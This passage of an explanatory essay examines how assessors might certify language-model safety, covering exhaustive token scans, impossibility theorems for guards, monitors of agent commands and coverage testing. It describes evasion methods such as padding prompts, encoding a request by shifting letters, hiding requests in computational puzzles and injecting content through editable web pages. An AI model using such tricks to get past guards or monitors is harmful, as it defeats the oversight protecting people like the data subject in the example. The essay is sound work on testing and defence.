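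Real computers round their numbers, however, so a hidden state can take only a limited number of values. For a state of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, the limit is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. With a vocabulary of 200,000, there are more prompts than that at a length of 3,722 tokens, so some long prompts must share a last state. Coarser rounding makes collisions more likely. Von Strauss found a modest number among sampled prompts after rounding the hidden states to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits. The theorem also does not cover some common training practices, such as limiting the size of updates or calculating them at low precision.

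These collisions would not help an assessor much. The counting argument shows that they exist but does not identify any, and two prompts with the same last state are guaranteed only the same probabilities for the next token. Later tokens also depend on states at earlier positions, which may differ.

Injectivity doesn't prevent a looser grouping, in which prompts with different probabilities get the same verdict. If two versions of a question lead to refusal with probabilities 0.98 and 0.97, both might meet the certificate's threshold. At temperature 0, small differences in probability often don't change the response. The theorem shows that a model keeps the information that distinguishes prompts, but not how much that information affects the response.

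Could an assessor group prompts by their temperature-0 response instead? Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, prove that a model with finite precision can produce only finitely many. For a prompt of *m* positions, with *d* numbers per position, a maximum size *r* for each position's list and a rounding step ε, their upper bound is

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

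This limit doesn't help reduce the number of tests. Even if *r* were as small as ε, the limit would allow about 10¹⁹⁵⁴ responses per position when *d* is 4,096, far more than the 200,000 different tokens a position can hold. The limit is so large because Meyer and colleagues allow prompts made of arbitrary numbers as well as real tokens. Their work shows that most very long outputs can't be produced by any prompt of a given length, but this doesn't protect Jane Doe, because an email address is only a few tokens long. The result also applies only to responses at temperature 0. With random sampling, a response that no prompt produces at temperature 0 could still appear up to half the time.

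An assessor ideally wants to sort prompts into those that lead to a violation and those that don't, but doing so is the original problem. An intermediate grouping, such as "all polite requests for a customer's address", would save work only with a proof that covers every prompt in the group. That proof has to be based on the model's weights, not on similar wording.

### Conversations, documents, images and chance

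A prompt includes any earlier conversation, but the count so far has treated it as a single message. The imaginary machine can test the 60,000 ways to ask the chatbot for an address, one at a time, in a fraction of a second. Two questions in a row make 3.6 billion combinations, which take an hour to test, and three in a row take nearly seven years. These figures assume the chatbot has only one possible response to each question. But it may word its earlier responses in many ways, and each wording leads to a different later prompt.

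Retrieved documents and tool results also enter the context window as tokens. They let more of the possible sequences reach the model, though the theoretical maximum stays the same because it already counts every sequence that fits. A company might limit users to 100 characters and then let the chatbot read web pages that fill the rest of the window. Anyone who can edit one of those pages controls part of the prompt. If the chatbot searches the customer database, the same question can produce a new prompt every time a record changes.

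Images need a separate count because many models convert them into lists of numbers without using the text vocabulary. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible settings. The number of possible images of this size has more than 362,000 digits, about as many digits as the number of possible 68,000-token text prompts. Most of these images look like static, and others differ from each other only by a shade too faint to notice, but the model can still respond differently to them.

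Random sampling multiplies the work again, because a single prompt has many possible responses. The chatbot leaks Jane Doe's address about once in 85 attempts, so an assessor needs to run that prompt around 250 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the leak. A leak that occurs once in a million attempts would require three million runs. Exhaustive testing is therefore much easier at temperature 0, provided the serving software reliably gives the same response to a given prompt each time.

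### Where testing every input has worked

Enumerating the first row of the table is entirely practical, and researchers have done it to look for faulty tokens. Developers usually build a vocabulary separately from training the model, so some tokens may rarely appear in the training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that disrupts several models that reuse that vocabulary.

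Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a quick way to find such tokens. They ranked the vocabulary by signs in the weights that a token had received little training, then tested the top 2%. They prompted the model to repeat a string and counted a token as faulty if the model gave it a probability below 1%. For one model, OLMo v1.7, they also tested all 49,575 tokens that suited the method. The full scan confirmed 191 faulty tokens, of which testing only the top 2% had found 175 (92%). That rate is good for a search, but a certificate stating that no tokens outside the top 2% were faulty would have been false, because 16 were.

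A 2024 study by Li and colleagues covered 182,517 tokens from seven models, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes a more selective method, which uses the model's gradients to search for tokens that make its predictions uncertain. This method finds many faulty tokens with fewer tests, but lacks the guarantee that comes with testing every token.

In 2026, Tang and colleagues returned to complete scans, giving ten models three tasks for every token in their vocabularies: repeat it, spell it and count its characters. This took about 5.5 million prompts, which the imaginary machine would run in six seconds. They used temperature 0 and a fixed random seed, so one run per prompt was enough in their setup. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its vocabulary.

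That share is far higher than the 0.4% that Land and Bartolo found in OLMo, probably mostly because the tests differ. Tang and colleagues count a token as faulty if the model miscounts its letters, a mistake that models also make with common words. Between 15% and 29% of the faulty tokens failed only the counting task. Even when every input is tested, the rule for what counts as a fault still has to be chosen carefully.

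A complete scan of the tokens also covers only the prompts in which they appeared. It can show that a model correctly repeats all 128,256 tokens after the words "Repeat the string", but other instructions need their own tests. In their repairs of Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues accepted a replacement only if it passed seven specific tests. About 2% of the accepted replacements still failed the final three tasks, which covered the same skills in different words.

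Neighbouring tokens also matter. Ignoring how pairs of tokens behaved together lowered the repair rate on the same model from 87.5% to 81.7%. Testing every pair in the model's vocabulary would take more than 60 billion prompts per task, so the researchers tested only the pairs that came up in their search. An assessor therefore can't infer from scanning tokens one by one that every prompt built from them is safe.

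In one special case, testing tokens one by one solves a problem about whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a program that recovers an unknown prompt from the hidden states the prompt produced. The program tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then keeps that token and moves to the second. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. In their experiment on 100 prompts, the program recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It works because each hidden state confirms one token. A search for policy violations has no such signal, because a prompt's first three tokens don't reveal whether some continuation will produce Jane Doe's address.

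Inputs with a fixed form are easier to enumerate. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues studied whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. Four options have 24 possible orders, so 100 questions need 2,400 tests. They call this impractical on a large scale and test only a selection of orders. That seems too pessimistic for certification, because the full benchmark they drew on has 14,070 questions and would need 337,680 tests, fewer than Tang and colleagues ran on a single model with a large vocabulary.

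The chatbot's list of 60,000 questions is smaller still, and a company could make it the complete set of permitted inputs. But the list grows quickly if users can add something of their own. One free token in each question raises the total to 12 billion prompts, which the imaginary machine would take a little over three hours to test, and two free tokens would raise the time to 76 years.

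## What the impossibility proofs rule out

When a set of prompts is too large to test in full, a claim about every prompt in it needs a proof. Several published theorems seem to show that no such proof can exist. Most are sound, but they rule out less than their titles suggest. One theorem, which a US government agency publicised in June 2026, concerns a property of prompts that has little to do with safety.

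### Decidable and undecidable questions

A yes-or-no question about many possible inputs is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer. Otherwise it is undecidable. "Does this response contain one of the 3,000 addresses in the customer database?" is decidable, because a program can scan the text. "Does this program ever stop?" is undecidable, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program D always answered it correctly. Someone could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then runs forever if D's answer is "stops" and stops if D's answer is "runs forever". D's answer about G would be wrong either way, so no such D exists.

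Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to nearly everything a program might do. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses it in roughly this form: if a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

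"Never prints Jane Doe's address" is a property of this kind. If we take any program M that prints nothing and add a final instruction to print the address, the new program prints it if and only if M stops. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program ever prints the address would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the more concrete example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled since 1742. Test runs of up to a million steps find no forbidden operation.

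Rice's theorem applies to algorithms that must handle every program, so it doesn't rule out proving something about one particular program, as the developers of seL4 did for their kernel. A language model with fixed weights, a finite context window and a limit on response length always stops, unlike some of the programs that Turing's argument covers.

Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence, and Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that choosing attacks more cleverly doesn't remove this limit. An automated attacker that reports "safe" after a limited number of failed attempts on each program will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its guesses are.

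### Vassilev's argument

Vassilev's impossibility proof for guards, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts a theorem that Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 about *K*(*x*), the length of the shortest program that outputs a string *x*. A million repetitions of the letter "a" have a small *K* because a short loop prints them, while a million random letters have a large one. Chaitin showed that a consistent proof system cannot prove, for any string, that *K*(*x*) exceeds a certain limit. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) points out that when *K*(*x*) does not exceed a limit, this is easy to prove, since anyone can produce the short program and run it.

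Vassilev's argument starts with prompts of unlimited length and a policy that blocks some of them. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof.

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Putting "I would like to get some information about the weather. Ignore this." in front of a blocked prompt makes a longer one with the same effect, so there is no longest blocked prompt.
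2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*. The program then outputs that *x*.
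4. This search program is short. The number *n* appears in it once and takes up about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would have output *x*, just after the checker had accepted a proof that every such program is longer than a million bits. So the search never succeeds, and the checker never verifies the statement for any blocked prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

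For a finite context window, Vassilev distinguishes two cases. If every blocked prompt is the output of some program of at most *n* bits, the statement is false for every blocked prompt. Otherwise, there is at least one blocked prompt that no such program outputs, and the same search argument applies to it.

Vassilev, who works at the US standards institute NIST, concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. NIST's June 2026 announcement of the result quotes Vassilev: "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

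### Does any prompt get past the guard?

Other writers have restated this result, but apparently nobody has published a reply to it. The objections below are therefore new and unreviewed, but a reader can test them using only the five steps above.

The unprovable truth in step 5 is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, which has no bearing on whether a guard blocks that prompt. The guard does block it, because Vassilev defines the set from which *x* comes as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". When first introducing the checker, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a truth, that *x* is a prompt the policy finds unacceptable. The proof never uses this example and relies instead on the statement about program length.

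A small example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the chatbot's operator forbids any prompt containing "Jane Doe", and a ten-line guard searches each prompt for those eight characters. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the theorem holds and every step of the argument applies. Some of these prompts have a shortest program whose length nobody can verify. The guard still blocks every forbidden prompt and passes every other one, because it only has to look for the name.

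A guard that blocks every prompt is a cruder example of the same point, because all five steps of the proof apply to it too. Vassilev could fairly answer that such a system isn't aligned, since the article defines alignment as blocking undesirable prompts while processing acceptable ones. But the proof never uses the requirement to process acceptable prompts, so it can't show that the two requirements conflict, and the guard for Jane Doe's name meets both.

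The finite version also has a problem when short programs output every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But the statement is false here, and the theorem was supposed to provide a true statement that the checker cannot verify. No sound checker accepts a proof of a false statement, so the theorem is satisfied only trivially.

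In the other case, the search program has to be shorter than *n* bits. Vassilev ensures this by letting *n* grow, but a finite context window limits how far it can grow. A prompt of a million tokens has about four million characters, or 32 million bits, and a program that stores the prompt and prints it is barely longer. Once *n* is much above 32 million, the statement is therefore false for every prompt that fits in the window. But the search program has to contain the checker, and a guard model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, about 4,000 times too many. The argument can work for a small checker, provided the policy blocks some prompts that are hard enough to compress. Even then, its conclusion is about compression. A list of every forbidden prompt that fits in the window would be a perfect finite guard, although nobody could write it down.

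There is a better case for Vassilev's position than this proof. Step 1 shows that a finite list of complete prompts cannot block every version of a request, since adding a remark about the weather to a listed prompt produces an unlisted one. Chaitin's method also proves the claimed conclusion for a few odd policies. If an operator banned every prompt that no program of less than half its length can output, perhaps as a crude defence against hidden messages, no guard could apply the ban exactly to prompts of unlimited length. The theorem for unlimited prompts also holds if read literally, as a limit on what a fixed checker can verify.

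The article's informal argument is more persuasive. People can express one request in endless ways, including metaphor, role play and gradual escalation over a conversation, and a finite set of rules has to cover them all. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate. That is evidence about current systems and not a theorem, but it is enough to justify NIST's advice to keep monitoring and updating guards.

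### When an exact guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report by Amer, Kinczel and Long (November 2026), gives a theorem about guards in terms of the mistakes they make. The report calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden response, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound.

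The main result is that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. One direction is immediate, because an algorithm that decides whether a response is forbidden is itself an exact guard.

For the other direction, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden. They run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible sequence of random choices, until it outputs *w*. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. They then give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it, and the guard blocks *w* exactly if *w* is forbidden. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so if the policy is undecidable, no exact guard can exist.

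Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, say 50, an engineer could make it exact by adding a list of the 50 correct verdicts, but an undecidable policy has no exact guard. A sound guard, which never allows a forbidden response, must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. A guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some response.

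The theorem applies to policies that judge a response by its truth or its effects. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are false, or which programs would perform a harmful action when run. They prove the same about messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only for an imaginary recipient. This recipient carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they note that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

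If a policy forbids infinitely many responses, no algorithm can determine from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. This is true even of decidable policies, so an assessor will never have a tool that correctly approves or rejects every guard a company might submit. A programmer can still prove that a particular guard is sound.

### Where the theorem leaves room

The assumption that a model can produce every string is nearly true at temperature 1, where every token has some chance of being chosen. But real software limits the length of a response, so the number of possible responses is finite, though enormous. The forbidden responses therefore form a finite list, and a guard that checks each response against this list blocks all of them and nothing else.

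Knowing that such a list exists may not help anyone find it. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the matching guard. Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result for tables of an agent's unsafe inputs. Suppose the policy forbids programs that would ever delete a file, and the chatbot writes a version of Pérez-Acle's program that deletes a file if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The program fits in a response, and it either belongs on the list or doesn't. An exact guard therefore exists, but nobody knows which of the two possible lists is right.

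Policies about wording are much easier to check. If the rule is a list of banned phrases or simple text-search patterns, a guard can read the response once from start to finish and classify it correctly. The chatbot's rule against email addresses can be checked this way once the assessor has listed which spellings of "at" and "dot" count.

An exact guard for a rule about wording can still fail to protect Jane Doe. A user might ask for her address with each letter shifted one place in the alphabet, so that "jane" becomes "kbof". The response contains no banned string, and the user can decode it in seconds. Amer and colleagues report that Glukhov and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that censorship is impossible when the recipient can reverse an encoding, even for responses of limited length. That proof is compatible with Amer and colleagues' own result, because their policy is a fixed set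 of strings, while Glukhov and colleagues' policy depends on what the recipient can decode. Glukhov and colleagues also describe attacks that combine several permitted responses, like the questions about Jane's employer and its address format.

Exact enforcement is also possible when the violation is an action that software can detect and stop. A monitor that checks each command just before it runs can block an email to an outside address without predicting whether the program will try to send one. No algorithm can make that prediction correctly for every program from its text. Monitoring works only if the operator can list the forbidden commands and the monitor can intercept all of them. If the violation is delivering text with a forbidden meaning, the monitor has the same problem as the guard.

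Finally, the theorem treats all strings alike, regardless of how often they occur. For any distribution of responses, some finite set accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted responses in that set and blocks everything else lets no forbidden response through, and wrongly blocks fewer than 1 response in 1,000. Amer and colleagues point out that such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, though somebody would still have to work out which responses in the set are permitted.

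An impossibility theorem of this type therefore sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use. Pérez-Acle's simulations are consistent with this, since the obstruction was rare in 2.2 million random programs and appeared mainly in programs built to defeat the checker. This is reassuring about accidental failures, but attackers build such programs deliberately.

### Decidable but too costly

Deployed models are finite, so the amount of computation needed to decide a question about them usually matters more than whether it is decidable. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) begin with Rice's theorem, then point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always stops. If its input has *L* bits, one can run all 2ᴸ inputs and judge each output. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, though they accept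 that checking them all is intractable.

They prefer to run the judge on every output while the model is in use and replace any output it rejects with a harmless fixed one. The combined system can never violate the rule as the judge applies it. The judge must also stop, and Amer and colleagues' theorem establishes when the judge can be exact. An agent that calls a model in an open-ended loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

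A version of the paper appeared in 2025 under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that halting machines resolve only part of the problem. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It may be possible to check each finite system separately, but no general method can certify a safety statement for all of them together. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general AI would need this wider guarantee, because a system that rewrites itself could become any finite system.

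The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed system is decidable, and a certificate covers a single configuration. The reply would matter to an assessor asked to certify a system that keeps changing its own weights.

Several results describe how much computation checking can require. In Pérez-Acle's setting, a rule that covers only a program's first *T* steps is decidable, because a checker can run the program for *T* steps. But any checker that is always right needs almost that much time for at least one program.

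Franco and Gershenson study agents that combine a language model with a tool for running code. If the tool has no time limit, an agent can use it to run one program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe then means solving the halting problem, even though the language model itself is finite. With limits on context, numerical values and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. Such problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

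Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying the safety of a policy (a system's rule for turning inputs into outputs) is coNP-complete. This means that a bad input is quick to check once found, but no known method can quickly rule out bad inputs in every case. Yao assumes that the architecture can represent any yes-or-no function on a given number of inputs, and that the verifier must handle the worst case.

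The assumptions are reasonable for a theorem about a whole class of systems, but a developer only has to verify one system. Chip designers routinely check that two circuits compute the same function. This problem is also coNP-complete, but the checks are feasible because real circuits are seldom close to the worst case. A worst-case result is far from enough to support Yao's broader conclusion that no system can be both AI and safety-critical. Yao also argues that safe policies have zero volume among all possible ones. This would make them very hard to find by chance, but a designer can sometimes build one deliberately. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a network that should output a number between 0 and 1 may produce any number, and one line of code fixes this by clipping the output.

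Cryptography provides a different sort of barrier. As Amer and colleagues summarise it, a 2025 paper by Ball and colleagues shows, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does. For example, if an attacker hides a request in a puzzle that takes a minute of computing to solve, a model that has several minutes can read it, but a filter that has a tenth of a second per prompt cannot. An operator could give the filter as much computing as the model, but would then pay for roughly twice as much computing in total.

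In 2023, Wolf and colleagues instead studied how much effort an attack takes. They modelled a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved parts, and proved that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a probability above zero, and that the behaviour becomes more likely as the prompt gets longer. This result comes closer than Vassilev's theorem to showing that evading prompts exist. However, it applies to a model without a guard, assumes the mixture describes the model fairly, and may require a prompt too long for a given context window.

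### Merely unproved

An assessor who turns down a universal claim should know which kind of obstacle is in the way, because the remedies differ.

| Obstacle | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | Deciding, for programs of any length that the chatbot might write, whether each would ever delete a file | A different question, such as whether the program deletes a file within its first 1,000 steps |
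| Decidable but too costly | Running all 100-token prompts at temperature 0 to see whether any of them produces a listed address | A method that covers many prompts at once, or a smaller set of permitted prompts |
| Unproved | Whether the Goldbach program would ever delete a file | A proof, or a counterexample |

A claim that hasn't been proved may still be provable. No theorem prevents mathematicians from settling Goldbach's conjecture, which would also settle whether the program is safe. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a question about a single program. The answer is either yes or no, so an algorithm that prints the correct answer exists, even if nobody knows which answer that is.

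The claim about 100-token prompts belongs in two rows of the table, because testing all 10⁵³⁰ prompts is infeasible, but whether a shorter argument could cover them is unproved. Short arguments can cover very large input sets, as when Dijkstra needed only two cases for a program with infinitely many inputs. The hardness results don't rule out such an argument for the chatbot, because they apply to the worst system in a large family, and the chatbot may be far from the worst. But an assessor cannot sign a certificate on the chance that someone will find one.

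## Coverage testing with a structured set of prompts

An assessor who cannot run every prompt or prove a claim about all of them can still choose test prompts systematically. A coverage criterion is a rule for deciding when a finite test set has tested enough of a system. Programmers have used such criteria for decades. A coverage figure looks attractive on a certificate because it can reach 100%, but its meaning depends on what the criterion counts.

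### Coverage of ordinary code

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. Full branch coverage also requires the tests to take every decision in the code both ways. Suppose the chatbot's guard searches each response for an "@" sign and passes the response if there is none. If there is one, the guard looks up the address on the company's public list and passes the response only if the address is listed. Three tests cover every line and branch: a response with no address, one with a public address and one with Jane Doe's.

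The guard can handle all three correctly and still let through "jane dot doe at example dot com", because nobody wrote any code for that spelling. Coverage is better at exposing gaps in the tests. If the tester had forgotten the public address, the coverage report would list the lines that never ran, making it obvious what to try next.

Line coverage is almost useless for a language model. The software applies the same multiplications and additions to every prompt, so "Good morning" executes practically every line that a request for Jane Doe's address does, and a single test brings coverage close to 100%. Two prompts get different responses because different numbers pass through the same code, and the weights that shape the responses are data, which line coverage doesn't measure. Testers therefore count other things, such as attributes of the prompts, activity inside the network or the meanings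 of the texts.

### Covering combinations of attributes

Combinatorial testing describes each prompt by a short list of attributes. If a prompt asks for contact details, these might include the language, the tone, the reason given and who the user claims to be. Ten attributes with 5 values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one cent to run and judge each prompt, testing every combination once would cost nearly $98,000.

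A cheaper aim is to cover every combination of *t* values. If *t* is 2, every pair of values from two different attributes, such as "French" with "claims to be a police officer", must appear in at least one test. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

Each test contains 45 pairs, so it takes at least 25 tests to cover every pair. A test set that does so is called a covering array.

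For 10 attributes, 25 tests are too few. They would have to contain each pair of values exactly once, so no two tests could share more than one value. Each of the ten values in a given test would appear in four other tests, and no other test would be counted twice. That would require 40 other tests, but there are only 24. By the same argument, an array of 25 tests can have at most six attributes, and arrays with six exist.

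Fifty tests are enough to cover every pair of values for ten attributes with five values each. The attributes go in a grid of two rows and five columns, with each attribute's values numbered from 1 to 5. The first 25 tests give both attributes in a column the same number and use an array for five attributes to cover every pair of values from different columns. The other 25 tests give one number to the whole top row and one to the whole bottom row, going through all 25 combinations, which covers every pair of values within a column. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that search for smaller arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

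| Values combined (*t*) | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 6 | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The case for a small *t* comes from studies of ordinary software. In 2004, researchers led by Richard Kuhn of NIST reported that a single condition or a combination of two was enough to trigger about 97% of the known failures in recalled medical devices and about 76% of those in a web browser. No failure in the study needed more than six conditions. If no failure in a system needs more than *t* conditions, covering every combination of *t* values is as good as exhaustive testing. The researchers noted that this holds only if each variable has few possible values and behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events.

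Prompts meet neither proviso. "Polite" covers thousands of wordings, but a test uses only one of them, and a conversation is a sequence of events. Ordinary failures also tend to be simple because programmers write decisions with only a few conditions, whereas a language model combines thousands of numbers at every step. Nobody seems to have repeated Kuhn's count for violations of a content policy, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of failure.

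Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, ran such a test on four small models that answer questions about images. They used five ways of degrading the image, such as blurring it, and five ways of corrupting the question, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations on each of 1,500 questions. In one case, a model correctly answered that a colour was black when the image was slightly blurred or the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made together.

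Of the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, 29% for Qwen2.5-VL and 26% for Qwen3-VL failed under at least one combination of changes, although only about one combined test in 200 failed. Wan and Wang then evaluated covering arrays of 25 tests, which included every pair of values from four attributes: the image change, its strength, the text change and its strength. On average, an array would have found 53% of the affected questions for one model and 57% for the other.

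The arrays cover every pair of values, yet they missed more than two-fifths of the affected questions, so those questions must have failed only when three or four particular values coincided. This is consistent with Kuhn's limit of six, since there were only four attributes to combine, but it suggests that testing only pairs is inadequate for models of this kind. The arrays found more affected questions than random selection, which found about 43%, but fewer than running the strongest changes first, which found 65% to 68%. These failures are wrong answers about pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about leaked addresses.

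A covering array can also cover orderings. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions with six of the 24 possible orders of four options. Together, the six orders put any three options in every possible sequence exactly once. A question failed if GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer in any of the six orders differed from its answer in the original order, whether or not either answer was right. In marketing, where the model got 88% of the original questions right, 21% of questions failed. In algebra, where it got 21% right, 98% failed.

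For four subjects, the researchers also ran all 23 alternative orders. The six tests had caught between 78% and 100% of the questions that failed the full set, including 63 of 70 in business ethics. That is a good result for about a quarter of the work, but the researchers did not compare it with six orders picked at random. If a question fails in 6 of the 23 orders, six random orders will include at least one of those failures 88% of the time, so the careful design may have contributed little.

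The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order. Covering arrays were developed for programs that always give the same output for the same input, where one test of each combination is enough. In the array of 50 tests described above, each pair appears twice on average. If a pair triggers a leak once in 85 attempts, as the Jane Doe prompt does, running the array once has about a 2% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance would take about 125 runs of the array, or 6,250 responses.

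All of this depends on the list of attributes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention a study by Garn and colleagues that treats each word of a sentence as an attribute and its synonyms as the values. This varies the wording systematically, but it would not turn a direct question into a role play. *TestifAI* (2026), which studies combined changes to a network's inputs, argues that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning aim at diversity and don't predict how interactions affect behaviour. So even if a model passes every test in an array, that is no basis for predicting how it will handle the combinations the array left out.

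### Counting active neurons

Some researchers have looked for a closer equivalent of line coverage inside the network. A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and converts the sum into an output, called its activation. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test. If *N* is the set of neurons, *T* the test set, *a*(*n*, *x*) the activation of neuron *n* on test *x*, and *h* the threshold, then

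$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \max_{x \in T} a(n,x) > h\}|}{|N|}$$

A finer version, *k*-multisection neuron coverage, records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, divides that range into *k* equal sections, and measures the share of all sections that the tests reach. Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and three tests produce activations of 1, 2.5 and 7. The neuron counts as covered with a threshold of 5, but if its range is divided into ten sections, the tests have reached only three of them.

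Testers hope that a test set that activates more of the network will reveal more of its faults. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this for attacks on safety training in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary queries on four models with between 125 million and 27 billion weights. They then added 500 paraphrases of those queries, 500 harmful requests of the kind that safety-trained models refuse, or 500 attacks designed to get around the refusals.

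Paraphrases raised neuron coverage in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, by an average of 3% of its original value, while plain harmful requests raised it by 6% and attacks by 15%. A good criterion should behave this way, since paraphrases add little to a test set and attacks add a lot. Coverage in the other layers separated the groups less well. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose by about 2.8% both for the attacks and for the requests that the model normally refuses.

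But coverage may rise for attacks because they look unusual. It rose even in the two models that had no safety training to bypass, and Zhou and colleagues suggest unusual templates and instructions as one possible reason. None of their test sets added 500 new ordinary queries, so we can't tell how much new but harmless material would have raised coverage. Zhou and colleagues left out *k*-multisection coverage because it would require running a large model on all its training data. Storing the hidden states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes.

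In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) later tested seven coverage criteria on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. In the main comparison, they separated the effect of errors from that of novelty by making small changes to 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. Some changes left the classification correct, such as "How" becoming "Htow", and others caused an error, such as "medicine" becoming "medicwne". If coverage tracked faults, the changes that caused errors should have raised it far more.

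The difference averaged only about 0.3 percentage points. For models like Llama-2, one criterion that counts activations outside the range seen in training rose by 21.6 points with the harmless changes and 22.1 points with the harmful ones. Neuron coverage separated the two better at the highest of three thresholds, rising by 1.9 points with the harmless changes and 4.1 with the harmful ones. Most of the increase still came from adding new texts, whether harmless or harmful.

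At the lowest threshold, the 5,000 original texts already gave 100% neuron coverage in BERT, so adding thousands of texts that BERT got wrong could not raise the figure. A test set can therefore reach full coverage without including any of those errors. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. The same texts covered 97% of the neurons in Llama-2 at a threshold of 0.25 and 37% at 0.75, and an assessor has no principled reason to choose either threshold.

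Internal coverage was more successful at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared diverse test sets with sets made by slightly altering a few texts many times, and coverage ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks. It also helped somewhat in finding errors. Random changes to texts produced 1,589 misclassified texts out of 10,000. Favouring changes that raised neuron coverage produced 1,604, and using three criteria together produced 2,045. The combined search took about four and a half minutes of extra computing on those tasks, so an assessor who already has access to the weights might find it worthwhile.

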